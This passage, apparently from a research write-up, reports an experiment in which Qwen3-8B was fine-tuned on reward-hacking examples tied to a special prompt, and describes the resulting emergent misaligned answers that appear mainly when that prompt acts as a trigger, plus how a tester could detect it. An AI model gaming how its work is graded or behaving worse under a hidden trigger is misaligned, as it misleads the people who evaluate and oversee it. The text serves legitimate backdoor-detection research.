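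An experiment by Clarke and colleagues comes closer to misbehaviour that training produces by itself. They trained Qwen3-8B on examples of reward hacking, in which a model games the way its work is graded, and on ordinary answers under a normal prompt. The reward-hacking examples came with a prompt that asked for reward hacking, a technique meant to stop the habit from spreading to other situations. None of the data showed broader misbehaviour.

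When reward hacking made up 20% of the examples, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 15.7% of the time under the special prompt, compared with 4.3% before training. Under the normal prompt, the rate was 4.5%. Under an unseen prompt similar to the special one, it was 9.5%. When all the examples were reward hacking, the rate under the special prompt was only 6.7%.

Nobody wrote the broader misbehaviour into the data, although the researchers chose the prompt that became its trigger. A tester who used only the normal prompt would have found nothing, but one who knew the special prompt could have told 15.7% from 6.7% with about 100 answers from each model. The effect is modest, and the figures come from three runs per setting on one small model, with each run measured at the point in training when misalignment under the special prompt was highest. But researchers could use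 models like this to test the objection directly, by developing a detector on ordinary planted backdoors and checking whether it also finds misbehaviour that nobody put in the data.
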